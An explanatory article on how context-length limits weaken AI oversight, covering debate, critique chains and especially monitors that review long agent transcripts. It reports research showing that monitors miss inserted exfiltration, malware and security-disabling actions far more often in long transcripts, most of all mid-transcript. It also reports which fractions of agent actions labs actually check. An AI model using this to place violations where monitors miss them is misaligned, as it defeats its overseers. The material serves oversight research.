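# Context length limits in AI debate, critique and agent transcript review

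## What AI overseers must read

AI oversight means checking what an AI model has written or done. An overseer may decide whether an answer is correct, or whether an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser or a command line) followed its instructions. The overseer can be a person, but it is often another model because people cannot keep up. Some outputs are too long for a person to review in reasonable time and others require expertise that few people have, as Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*.

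An overseer has to read material before checking it. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and they tend to use long inputs less reliably than short ones. Researchers disagree about how much this harms oversight and how to fix it.

### Tokens, context windows and attention

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, or a single character such as a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives an average of about four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token in English. This is a rule of thumb, since models split the same text differently and the ratio varies by language.

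The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, compares it to working memory, as distinct from the text a model learned from in training. Everything in a request counts towards the window, including standing instructions, all earlier messages, and tool descriptions and results. The reply also counts, including the reasoning the model writes before it answers. An overseer with a million-token window therefore has somewhat less than a million tokens for the material under review.

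Newer Claude models have context windows of a million tokens, while older ones have 200,000. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* puts a million tokens at about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes context windows growing from 4,000 tokens to 128,000 and, at the extreme, 10 million.

Attention is the mechanism that lets a model use earlier text in its context window. For each token, the model weighs the relevance of the other tokens in view and draws information from them accordingly. Suppose a transcript contains a command that deletes a folder, and 300 pages earlier the user asked the agent to leave that folder alone. Attention makes it possible for a model to connect the two, but the model may still miss the connection because the user's request competes with everything else in the window.

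Doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of token pairs that might matter to each other, and Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a model's ability to capture these relationships as "stretched thin" at length. Models are also trained less on linking distant passages, because short texts are more common than long ones in the training data.

### Debate, critique chains and transcript review

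In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran debates of three rounds by default, with a limit of 150 words a turn. Each debater reads the question, the two possible answers, any source text, and the debate so far, then writes private reasoning and a public argument. The judge reads only the arguments and picks one of the two answers, so random guessing is right half the time.

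In some of these debates, such as those about stories of roughly 5,000 tokens, only the debaters can read the source. They quote passages to support their case, and a simple program marks each quotation as verified if those exact words occur in the story and unverified if they don't. The judge therefore knows whether a quotation is genuine, but not what surrounds it in the story.

A critique chain starts from answers instead of arguments. In the version that Wen and colleagues tested, two respondents each answer a question and show their working. A critic reads the question and both answers, writes an assessment and gives its own answer. At the next level, another critic reads the question, both answers and two such critiques, then gives an answer with reasons. The chain can continue upwards, and every critic reads everything from the levels below. The task is meant to get easier at each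 level. For example, checking the important steps picked out in a critique of a difficult mathematical proof is easier than checking the proof from scratch. In other designs, the critic returns a list of errors instead of an answer.

Transcript review is the method for overseeing agents. A transcript is the full record of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. A monitor, usually a model, reads it along with a description of the behaviour to look for, and either flags the transcript or lets it pass. A debate judge has two interested parties who have already searched the material, but a monitor gets the raw record, nearly all of it routine, without being told where to look or whether there is anything to find.

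Two numbers describe how well a monitor performs. Recall is the share of real violations that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. For example, a monitor might read 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain a violation. If it flags 15 of those 20, its recall is 75 per cent. If it also flags 49 of the 980 harmless transcripts, its false positive rate is 5 per cent. The people who review its alarms then receive 64 transcripts, fewer than a quarter of which contain a violation.

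Neither recall nor the false positive rate means much alone, because a monitor can achieve perfect recall by flagging every transcript, or a false positive rate of zero by flagging none. A monitor that flags none would also be right about 98 per cent of the transcripts in the example, so overall accuracy is a poor guide when violations are rare.

### How the reading grows

The length of a debate is easy to calculate. If each of two speakers writes *w* tokens in each of *R* rounds, the debate adds

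2 × *R* × *w*

tokens to whatever source text the judge reads. Five rounds of 300 tokens make 3,000. The default limits in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues allow 900 words in all, or about 1,200 tokens, roughly a quarter of the length of one of their stories. Whoever designs the debate sets both *R* and *w*, so the arguments stay as short as the designer likes. The source text is another matter. If two models argue over 400,000 tokens of program code, the debate itself is a trivial addition, and what counts is whether the judge must read the code as well.

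A critique chain also grows by a fixed amount per step. Let the question take *q* tokens and each answer or critique *w* tokens. The critic at level *n* then reads

*q* + 2 × *n* × *w*

tokens, because each level below it contributes two texts. With answers and critiques of 500 tokens, the first critic reads 1,000 tokens plus the question, the next 2,000 and the one after that 3,000. Producing all these texts costs effort too: Wen and colleagues reckon a first-level critique, with everything it depends on, at about three times the effort of a single answer, and the following levels at five and seven times.

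These numbers are small, but so was the material in the experiments. One of the reading tests used passages of 400 to 450 words. If the answers were instead two reports of 50,000 tokens each, every critic at every level would have to read 100,000 tokens, not counting any critiques.

Length is the biggest problem in agent sessions. A session of 1,000 actions, at 500 tokens for each action and its result, produces a transcript of 500,000 tokens, or about 375,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 25 hours to read it straight through, without pausing to work out what a command did. Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), which pooled 190 studies, puts the average for adults reading English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute. At that speed, the transcript would take more than an hour longer to read.

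Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, according to Martin and Roger in *Classifier Context Rot*. The overseer has little control over this length, since the number of actions depends on the task and on how the agent approaches it.

Compaction lets a session grow longer than the agent's own context window. When the window is nearly full, the software has the model summarise the work so far, replaces the earlier text with the summary and lets the agent continue. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, its coding agent, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and drops redundant tool results. The agent can then work for as long as the task requires while its context stays fairly short. A monitor that has to read the complete record may therefore face more text than the agent ever had in its context at once.

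### The hard limit and the hidden limit

Length can defeat an overseer in two ways. The simpler one is the hard limit, where the input does not fit in the model's context window. A 500,000-token transcript, for example, is two and a half times the length of a 200,000-token window. According to Anthropic's documentation, sending it to a Claude model with a window of that size returns the error "prompt is too long". The operator learns at once that no check has taken place, and must cut the transcript, summarise it, divide it into parts or find a model with a larger window. Some of these remedies lose information, but the operator knows that the monitor has not read the whole record.

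The other limit is that a model's performance declines as the number of tokens grows, even when the input fits well within the window. This is usually called context rot, and Anthropic warns developers about it in the same guide that lists the million-token windows. The decline has no clear threshold at which an operator could stop. Anthropic describes it as gradual, with models remaining highly capable on long inputs but becoming less precise at finding information and at reasoning across distant passages.

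The needle test, for some time the most popular test of long inputs, hides a fact in a long text and asks the model to find it. Many models score almost perfectly, and Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) argues that these scores made long inputs seem like a solved problem. But in the usual version, the question and the hidden sentence share their wording, so a model can pass by matching words. Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI applications, tested 18 models on simple tasks, varying the input length while keeping the difficulty fixed. Performance became less reliable as the inputs grew, and it fell faster when the hidden sentence resembled the question less. A monitor's work is more like this harder version, because an agent that leaks data does not usually describe the leak in the words of the monitor's instructions.

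Researchers express the hidden limit as an effective context length, the longest input at which a model still does a given task to a set standard. *RULER* (2024) tests models at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, sets a passing score and takes the longest input at which a model still reaches it. If the pass mark is 85 per cent and a model scores 93 per cent at 16,000 tokens, 88 at 32,000 and 79 at 64,000, its effective length on that test is 32,000 tokens. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling*, the effective length of most models that RULER covered was rarely more than half the claimed length. Those models are now old, so the proportion is weak evidence about current ones, but the definition is still useful. Effective length depends on the task as well as the model, so a good result at finding facts in essays does not show that a model can find sabotage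 in a transcript of the same length.

The hidden limit is dangerous for oversight because a model's output doesn't show when the model has passed it. A judge past its effective length still picks one of two answers. In Chroma's tests, when the text contained statements that resembled the right answer, OpenAI's GPT models often gave confident wrong answers, whereas two Claude models were more inclined to say that they could find no answer. Even that caution would not help a monitor much, because a monitor that missed a problem would report "nothing found", which is also the correct verdict on a clean transcript.

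The earlier example shows how hard it can be to notice that a monitor is missing more violations. Suppose that as transcripts get longer, the monitor's recall drops from 75 to 40 per cent while its false positive rate stays the same. It now flags 8 of the 20 violations instead of 15, and reviewers receive 57 alarms instead of 64. The only sign of the seven additional missed violations is this small drop in alarms, which reviewers could mistake for normal variation.

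Detecting such a drop requires planting known violations in transcripts as long as the real ones and counting how many the monitor catches. Martin and Roger note that earlier tests of monitors seldom included transcripts of more than 100,000 tokens. Average scores across models can also mislead, because models differ so much. In one experiment in *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven models lost up to 39 percentage points as sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, while the other five held steady or improved.

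One view is that long inputs make overseers unreliable, so a finding of no problems in a long transcript deserves less trust than the same finding in a short one. Another is that this weakness will pass because developers will train models to use long contexts as dependably as short ones. Others hold that an overseer need not read everything if some procedure directs it to the decisive passages, such as a debate in which each side gains by exposing the other's errors.

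## The case that long transcripts make monitors unreliable

A monitor that does well on short test transcripts may miss many more violations in long ones. Martin and Roger measured this difference in *Classifier Context Rot*, published in May 2026. Their experiments are the strongest evidence that monitors become unreliable on long transcripts. Roger works at Anthropic, which runs such monitors on its own agents, and Martin did the research in the company's fellows programme.

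### Building long transcripts with known violations

The researchers needed long transcripts in which they knew what the agent had done wrong. For the first set, they took a clean Claude Code transcript and added a harmful action to one of the agent's commands. The action either sent some of the user's data to an outside address or downloaded a program and ran it. These violations are obvious enough that the models could identify them when the transcript ended right after the harmful command.

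The other set started from MonitorBench, a collection of much shorter labelled transcripts. In the ones that Martin and Roger used, an agent switches off a security protection that it should have left on. This is harder to judge, because agents sometimes have good reason to change security settings and the monitor has to work out whether this one did. The researchers lengthened these transcripts by adding clean Claude Code sessions either before them or on both sides. The violation and its immediate surroundings stayed the same, so if a monitor caught the violation less often in the longer version, the added text must have been the reason.

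Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as monitors, each at several levels of reasoning effort. Their instructions resembled those Anthropic uses for its own monitoring. The prompt listed behaviours to flag, such as sabotage, deception, weakening security and acting against the user's intentions. It then gave the transcript, followed by advice on staying suspicious without flagging legitimate work. The model had to begin its answer with "true" or "false", so it could reason before giving a verdict only if its thinking mode was on.

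Martin and Roger adjusted the wording for each model until it flagged fewer than 2 per cent of clean transcripts, so no model could score well by flagging nearly everything.

### How much the monitors missed

All three models missed the MonitorBench violations 2 to 30 times more often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came before the transcripts than when they read the same transcripts alone. They also caught fewer of the obvious inserted actions in long transcripts than in short ones, and no model caught all of them in the long ones.

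Within the range from 2 to 30, a higher ratio does not necessarily mean a worse monitor. Suppose one monitor misses 2 per cent of violations in short transcripts, another misses 30 per cent, and both miss 60 per cent in long ones. The first monitor's miss rate rises thirtyfold and the second's only doubles, but the two are equally bad on long transcripts and the first is better on short ones. Since no monitor can miss more than 100 per cent of violations, a thirtyfold increase is only possible for a monitor that misses at most one in 30 in short transcripts. A company that tested such a monitor on short transcripts alone would see recall of about 97 per cent or more and might reasonably conclude that it was ready for use.

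Detection was worst with padding on both sides. With 500,000 tokens before the MonitorBench transcript and 100,000 after it, one model running without thinking caught only 5 per cent of the violations. Flagging 2 per cent of transcripts at random would catch 2 per cent of violations, so this monitor barely did better than chance. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking did far better, although its detection rate also fell.

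Martin and Roger also varied where in the transcript they inserted the action. The models did worst when it was near the middle, and this effect was again stronger without thinking.

More reasoning usually raised recall, but GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a larger reasoning budget when the padding came before the MonitorBench transcript. Opus 4.6 did not use the larger budget, so raising the limit may not produce more reasoning. Reasoning may help because the model can review the transcript and note anything suspicious just before giving its verdict, but the experiments did not test this explanation.

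### Checking more than once

Since a monitor does better when a violation is recent, one remedy is to check the session repeatedly as it grows instead of once at the end. In this method, called incremental monitoring, the monitor rereads the transcript from the beginning after each of the agent's actions, so every action is the last thing in the transcript for one reading. In the tests, more frequent checks caught more violations.

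The trouble is the cost. Take the earlier example of a session with 1,000 actions of 500 tokens each. The first check reads 500 tokens, the second 1,000 and the last 500,000. All the checks together read

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000) ≈ 250 million tokens

which is about 500 times the length of the session. Martin and Roger therefore also considered checking after only some of the actions. If the monitor checks after every fiftieth action, it makes 20 checks, the first of 25,000 tokens and the last of 500,000. Together these read

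25,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 5.25 million tokens

This is still more than ten times as many tokens as a single reading would take, but every action is within about 25,000 tokens of the end of the next transcript the monitor reads. At the same interval, a session twice as long, at a million tokens, would need 20.5 million tokens of reading, nearly four times as much. Prompt caching, in which the provider stores text that a model has already processed, can lower the price because each check begins with the same text as the one before.

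Repeated checking may also produce more false alarms. If each check had an independent 2 per cent chance of flagging a clean session, 20 checks would flag about a third of clean sessions at least once. The real figure is probably lower, because the checks mostly reread the same text and so will tend to make the same mistakes. Even so, an operator who adds checks needs to count false positives per session as well as per check.

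Checking early means the monitor doesn't have to read the text that comes after a violation, but no checking schedule removes the text that comes before it. In the tests with 800,000 tokens of padding before the violation, it was close to the end of the transcript, about where a well-timed check would find it, and all three models still missed more violations than they did in the short transcripts. The operator could cut the earlier text, but might then remove something the monitor needs, such as the user's instructions.

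### Reminders and training

Reminders use far fewer tokens than repeated readings. Martin and Roger followed each tool call with a reminder for the monitor to look for harmful actions. The models had recognised inserted actions when the transcript stopped right after them, and a reminder partly recreates that situation by putting the question next to the action. If each reminder took 30 tokens, 1,000 of them would add 30,000 tokens to the 500,000-token session, or 6 per cent.

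The reminders helped the models catch the obvious inserted actions, but not the MonitorBench violations with 300,000 tokens of padding on each side. This may be because a reminder mainly prompts the monitor to look at the latest command, which is enough when the command is plainly harmful but not when the monitor has to decide whether the agent had a good reason for it.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, by training it further on task examples of 65,000 tokens. One set of examples consisted of genuine transcripts with one-line harmful actions inserted, and used the same instructions as the later tests. The trained model became much better at finding inserted actions of this kind, but its improvement on the MonitorBench transcripts with padding in front was too small to be statistically significant.

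For a second set of examples, a program generated long records unrelated to coding, such as a fictional company's spending log with a policy on which employees needed approval for which purchases. The model had to find breaches of the policy. This is a sensible stand-in for monitoring because the model must apply a rule to a long and mostly innocent record, and a program can produce unlimited examples with known answers. But training on the spending log only slightly improved detection of inserted actions, and it made the model worse on the padded MonitorBench transcripts. The researchers then tried a wider variety of logs, without success.

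Martin and Roger concluded that neither set was good enough for training a real monitor. They suspect that the model trained on inserted actions had mostly learned to notice commands that looked out of place. They also conclude from its improvement that models may be able to monitor long transcripts better than they do when given ordinary instructions. If so, training could reduce some of the weakness without any change in how models process long texts.

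Training on one kind of monitoring can carry over to another. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models to answer yes-or-no questions about conversations and transcripts. They trained some models to recognise users asking for help with cyberattacks, then tested whether those models could tell if an agent had taken a dangerous action that nobody had requested. The models gained 75 per cent of the improvement that training directly on the second task would have given them.

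In the same experiments, a model trained on harmful requests sometimes ignored a new question about similar material, a failure that would matter in a monitor. Asked whether the user was French, it still answered "yes" for harmful requests, although it had answered correctly before training. Further training on general instructions largely fixed this. But the experiments tested transfer from one subject to another, so they give little evidence about transfer from short transcripts to long ones. A company that fine-tunes its monitor on short examples would still have to test it on full-length transcripts.

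### How far the results reach

The padded transcripts are artificial because they join unrelated sessions end to end. A real session of the same length usually has an overall purpose, and its later steps build on earlier ones. It is unclear which kind is easier to monitor. A harmful episode may stand out more when it interrupts unrelated work, but the changes of subject may also distract the monitor. The experiments show that added text can make monitors miss violations, but the exact numbers may not hold for real sessions.

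The yes-or-no answers don't show why a monitor misses more violations in long transcripts. It may have become worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, or it may simply have become less likely to answer "true" about any transcript. The second problem would be easier to fix, because the operator could reword the instructions for long transcripts until the monitor flagged more of them. Telling the two apart would require precise false positive rates at each length, which the researchers did not measure. For the same reason, Martin and Roger trust their comparisons of one model at different lengths more than their comparisons between models. Two monitors can both stay under the 2 per cent limit even if one raises alarms considerably more readily than the other.

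Every violation in the tests took up only a short stretch of the transcript. Some harm results from many steps that each look innocent, and a monitor can recognise it only by connecting them. Martin and Roger did not test such cases but think they could be even harder to detect.

Some later evidence suggests that length is not always the main difficulty. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six models as judges of agents' work, including Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the newer GPT-5.5. Longer runs were not harder to judge when the models only had to decide whether a run had succeeded or failed. Runs on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, were as long as the software engineering runs, but the judges' F1 scores were about 88 per cent on TerminalBench and about 70 per cent on software engineering. F1 combines recall with precision, which is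 the share of flagged runs that really failed.

This is weaker evidence against Martin and Roger than it looks. Comparing two kinds of work at the same length shows that the kind of work matters, but not what would happen if the same run became longer. Deciding whether a run failed is also a different task from looking for violations. A failed run may well end with an error message or an unfinished product, while an agent can complete its task and still have done something forbidden along the way.

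The judges did much worse when they had to find the step at which a run went wrong, and this task did get harder with length. On software engineering, GPT-5.5 picked the exact step in 21.9 per cent of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 26.8 per cent. Counting answers within three steps of the right one raised the figures to 48.7 and 45.8 per cent. An approximate location still helps whoever follows up an alarm, because at 500 tokens a step, the chosen step and the three on either side take about ten minutes to read, compared with 25 hours for the whole session. But in more than half of the cases, the mistake would be outside those steps.

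Performance can also fall at much shorter lengths than those in *Classifier Context Rot*. *TRACE* (2026) compared methods of judging whether an agent's behaviour is safe, at eight lengths up to more than 8,000 words, or roughly 11,000 tokens. One method, MAGE, keeps notes of a fixed size and updates them as the agent works. Its score on the test's safety measure fell from about 78 to 55 per cent. The paper's own method compresses the whole record before deciding which evidence matters, and its score on the same records fell only from about 79 to 76 per cent. The test added text in order of relevance, so 8,000 words of an ordinary session might do less damage. MAGE's decline also has a different cause from the one that Martin and Roger studied, because MAGE has to select its notes before the rest of the record shows what is important.

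### What laboratories publish about their own monitors

In its risk reports, Anthropic distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which examines what agents have already done, from safeguards that block actions or confine agents to a closed environment. One form of asynchronous monitoring is offline monitoring, the automated review of transcripts. Anthropic applies it to its employees' use of Claude Code and has separate checks for pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a similar monitor for them.

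Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes what these monitors read. One, running on Opus 4.6, receives only the agent's latest reply, not the conversation before it. It covers all replies written with extended thinking in the most common agent software, and 5 per cent of such replies elsewhere if they involve tools. Another, running on the newer Opus 4.8, receives the reply and everything in the agent's context before it. In common coding agents, it checks 25 per cent of the tool calls that could have a significant effect. In other internal traffic, it checks 0.2 per cent where tools are involved and 0.02 per cent where they are not.

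The first monitor reads only the latest reply, which keeps its input short, so context rot should be a minor problem. But it lacks the background. In the earlier example of the deleted folder, the command would look like routine tidying to a monitor that never saw the user's request.

The Opus 4.8 monitor sees the earlier context and works much like the incremental monitoring that Martin and Roger tested. Each tool call has a one-in-four chance of being checked when it is the latest action. Later checks may also cover it, but by then it is further back in the text. Even at this rate, the monitor would read about 63 million tokens if all 1,000 actions in the example session counted as significant and the agent's context kept the full record.

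It is difficult for outsiders to tell how well these monitors work on long sessions. Anthropic tests its monitors on synthetic transcripts that contain harmful actions and publishes how often they flag these transcripts, but not how many of the flagged transcripts get past later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but employees may have noticed only the obvious cases. Outsiders could judge the effect of length if the laboratories published recall separately for short and long transcripts, with violations placed at different points in the transcripts.

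## The case that better long-context models will solve the problem

Martin and Roger tested models from early 2026, and developers release better ones every few months. Optimists about long context therefore expect the weakness to be temporary. They point out that context windows are far larger than in 2023 and that models use them better each year.

In June 2023, the largest version of GPT-4 had a context window of 32,000 tokens, so the example session of 500,000 tokens would have filled it more than 15 times. The research group Epoch AI lists windows of 100,000 tokens for Claude 2 in July 2023, 2 million for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024 and 10 million for Meta's Llama 4 Scout in April 2025.

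### Why an overseer might need the whole record

A reader can detect some violations only by connecting distant parts of the record. Suppose a user tells an agent at the start to delete data only from the test database. At action 400 the agent edits a settings file so that the name "test" refers to the live database, and at action 900 it deletes everything in "test". Each step looks ordinary by itself, so three models that each read a third of the session would probably all report nothing. A single model that reads the whole session has the information needed to recognise that the agent destroyed live data.

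Searching or summarising the record first has a similar drawback. Subquadratic argues in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) that such methods can lose information before it is clear whether the model needs it. In the example, a summary could easily leave out the edit to the settings file, because the edit would not seem important until the deletion 500 actions later.

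Larger windows matter even more for agents that operate a computer through screenshots. Epoch AI estimates that at two screenshots a second and 250 tokens per screenshot, a million tokens cover about half an hour of work and 10 million cover about six hours. A monitor with a million-token window could not compare such an agent's actions in the afternoon with its actions in the morning.

### What the tests ask of a model

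Most of the optimists' evidence comes from tests that use artificial texts and known answers. The simplest is the single needle test. In *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*, nrehiew treats it as a check on whether a model can access its context window at all.

RULER makes the search harder and adds other kinds of work. *HELM Long Context*, by Mai and Attia, describes its 13 tasks, which fall into four groups. The retrieval tasks include texts with several needles, or with many similar needles of which only one is right. Tracing tasks require the model to follow a chain of references through the text. In aggregation tasks, it must combine information from the whole text, for example to find the most frequent words, so skipping any part can lead to a wrong answer. The last group consists of questions whose answers lie in a few passages among many irrelevant ones. Software generates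 the texts, so testers can make them as long as they like.

MRCR v2, a test that OpenAI publishes, gives the model a long conversation in which a user asks for many pieces of writing, sometimes repeating a request word for word. The user may ask eight times for a poem about tapirs, for example, and get a different poem each time. The model then has to reproduce a particular one, such as the second, with a given string of characters in front. It has to keep track of the order of the requests, because all eight have the same wording. A program measures how similar the reply is to the right poem and gives zero if the string is missing. A score of 60 per cent is an average similarity and does not mean that the model chose the right poem 60 per cent of the time.

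GraphWalks fills the context window with a network of points joined by one-way links. The points have meaningless names made of letters and digits. One task is to name a given point's parents, which are all the points that link directly to it. The other, breadth-first search, is to name every point exactly a certain number of steps from a starting point. To find the points two steps from A, the model must first find the points A links to, perhaps B and C, and then the points B and C link to. The relevant links can be anywhere in the text, and an error at the first step carries over into the next. The score is F1, so a model loses marks both for leaving out correct points and for naming wrong ones.

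### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, only two models scored above 90 per cent on RULER at 128,000 tokens, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of published results. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 94.4 per cent and Jamba 1.5 Large scored 95.1, while GPT-4 scored 81.2. SubQ Savant, which Subquadratic released in December 2026, scores 92.6 per cent at 4 million tokens. The length at which the best models could score above 90 per cent grew roughly thirtyfold in about two years.

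MRCR v2 was harder for models. With eight identical requests and inputs of around a million tokens, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 10.2 per cent in February 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16.4 per cent in June. The next table shows later models in order of release. The figures for the first three come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, a document on the model's capabilities and safety. The figures for GPT-5.4 come from *Long Context Benchmarks*, and those for Opus 4.7 come from the technology site All Things How.

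| Model | MRCR v2, 128,000 to 256,000 tokens | MRCR v2, about 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.4% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 32.2% |

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 came out within about a month of each other and both have million-token context windows, but near that length Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high. GPT-5.4 scored 97.3 per cent at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 86 per cent at 64,000 to 128,000. With a pass mark of 80 per cent, its effective context length on this test would be 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of its window.

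Small differences between developers' scores mean little, because test conditions vary. Published results for GPT-5.2 at up to 256,000 tokens range from 63.9 to 77 per cent, depending on who ran the test, how much reasoning they allowed and how they averaged the results. But test conditions probably can't explain a gap of more than 40 points, especially as OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 at a very high reasoning setting.

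The drop in MRCR score from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 counts against expecting steady progress. According to All Things How, Anthropic said it was phasing out MRCR because the test stacks distractors in ways that don't reflect real use, and that GraphWalks was a better guide to applied reasoning over long inputs. This may be a good reason to care less about the score, but it doesn't explain why the score fell. Anthropic's argument is also less convincing for oversight than for other uses, because agents often run the same command or open the same file many times in a session, and a monitor may have to work out which of eight nearly identical commands came before the user gave permission.

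On GraphWalks, Opus 4.7 did improve, and so did the models after it. The published scores understate how much. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 combined 100 problems of about 256,000 tokens with 100 of about a million, whereas Anthropic reported the two sets separately for Opus 4.8. On breadth-first search, Opus 4.6 scored 61.5 per cent on the shorter problems and 41.2 per cent on both sets together. Its score on the longer problems must therefore have been about

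2 × 41.2 − 61.5 = 20.9 per cent

The best Claude score on the long search problems nearly quadrupled in four months. Opus 4.7's score was about 40 per cent, judging by the combined score of 58.6 per cent in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 2* and Anthropic's figure of 76.9 per cent for the shorter problems. Opus 4.8 scored 68.1 per cent on the long problems in May 2026. Agentpedia reports, from the system card, that Mythos 5 reached 79.4 per cent in June, and 97.5 per cent on naming parents at the same length.

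More recent Claude models are hard to place on these trends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, lists only one test under long context, and the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 lists the same one. In this test, ProgramBench, an agent receives a finished program and its documentation and has to write new code that behaves the same way. Opus 5 passed 83 per cent of the hidden checks after one attempt of up to a million tokens, and 93 per cent after five attempts that built on each other. Anthropic argues that the test is close to practical use, which is true of coding, but an overseer's work is different. The coding agent decides what to read and can run its program to find mistakes, while a monitor gets a record that someone else produced and usually has nothing to run.

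### Windows of 4 and 10 million tokens

Savant's 4-million-token window would hold eight of the example sessions. Ordinary attention needs a lot of computation at such lengths because it compares every pair of tokens. Savant uses sparse attention, in which the model selects the positions to attend to based on their content. The computation for both the selection and the attention grows only in proportion to the length. Subquadratic calculates that each attention layer needs 575 times less computation to read 4 million tokens than with ordinary attention. Savant begins its reply after 45 seconds at that length and after about 10 seconds at a million tokens.

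The lower cost also let Subquadratic train Savant directly on sequences of several million tokens, so its training included linking very distant passages. There is less evidence on how well it reasons about such passages than on how well it retrieves them. Savant scores 84.5 per cent on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning across documents, slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, but the documents in that test total at most 100,000 tokens. It scores 68 per cent on LongBench v2, which has texts of up to 2 million tokens.

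The startup Mirendil offers a model called Fern, which is designed for reading agents' transcripts and has a context window of 10 million tokens. Fern scores 100 per cent on single needles and 90 per cent on multi-key retrieval, where it must pick out one of many similar needles. It scores only 45 per cent on multi-hop questions, which require it to combine facts from different places. The test database example is a multi-hop problem because the monitor has to connect an instruction, an edit and a deletion, which a model can fail to do even when all three are in its window.

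### Epoch AI's argument from the trend

Epoch AI tried to measure how fast models are getting better at using their context windows. For each model, it plotted accuracy against the logarithm of input length, fitted a straight line and read off the length at which accuracy would be 80 per cent. It did this for questions about stories and for an easy version of MRCR with two identical requests, then averaged the two lengths. Among the top models, the average rose more than 250-fold in the nine months to June 2025, while the longest windows had been growing about thirtyfold a year.

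Epoch AI argues from these trends that models may soon work well with far longer inputs, even if progress slows to a fraction of its recent pace. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, has already improved how models use their contexts. Developers also have strong reasons to keep improving long-context performance. Long contexts could let models learn from months of earlier work, and they help with checking long outputs, which developers must do to reward good work in training. If this is right, overseers will benefit from improvements that developers would make anyway.

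Usable context length appears to be growing, but how fast is less clear. Epoch AI estimates that it grows 3,000-fold a year, with a plausible range of 200-fold to 20,000-fold. Estimates for individual models also vary widely. They are about 14,000, 26,000 and 877,000 tokens for the April, May and June 2025 versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 464 tokens for Llama 4 Scout, which has a 10-million-token window.

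The measure also overstated how well the best models handled long inputs. On the harder version of MRCR with eight requests, even the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80 per cent only at 8,000 tokens. Eight months later, Opus 4.6 scored 91.9 per cent at up to 256,000 tokens, on a slightly corrected version of the test. This thirtyfold increase on a much harder task supports the optimists better than the original figure of 250.

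Context windows have not kept growing at their earlier rate. If the longest window had continued to grow thirtyfold a year from Llama 4 Scout's 10 million tokens, it would have passed 2 billion by the end of 2026. Fern's window is still 10 million tokens, and Claude models remain at a million. This barely weakens the optimists' case as long as transcripts fit, because a monitor gains more from using a million tokens well than from having a billion-token window.

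Cost is one reason for the slowdown. Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window but did not release it because it was too expensive to run. Long inputs have since become cheaper. Some open models now use three layers of a less compute-intensive kind of attention for every ordinary attention layer. Epoch AI explains that this cuts the part of the compute that grows fastest with input length to a quarter. In March 2026, Willison noted that Anthropic charged its standard rate per token across the full million-token window of Opus 4.6, while OpenAI and Google still charged more for long inputs. Lower prices would also make repeated monitoring more affordable.

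### Finding a named fact and noticing an unnamed problem

These tests give the model more specific instructions than an overseer has. In MRCR, the model is told to find the second poem about tapirs, and in GraphWalks it is told where to start. A monitor has only a general description of misconduct, and usually nothing in the transcript fits it.

The suggested scoring for GraphWalks seems not to have been designed for cases in which there is nothing to find. When Anthropic ran the test, it noticed that the right answer to many problems was an empty list, but a model that correctly returned one scored zero, so Anthropic changed the scoring. This flaw matters for monitoring because a monitor's most common kind of success is correctly reporting that it found nothing.

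Independent tests on medical records suggest that thorough reading is still difficult for the newest models. In Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, models combine information from long, fragmented records, as an insurance claim reviewer would. GPT-6.2 Sol had the highest accuracy, at 98.9 per cent, but the highest completeness score was 64.8 per cent, by Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 had the most answers that were both complete and consistent with the record, at 43.9 per cent. The models seldom contradicted the record but often left out something important, as a monitor does when it misses a violation. The results don't show how much of this is due to length, since models might also omit things from short records.

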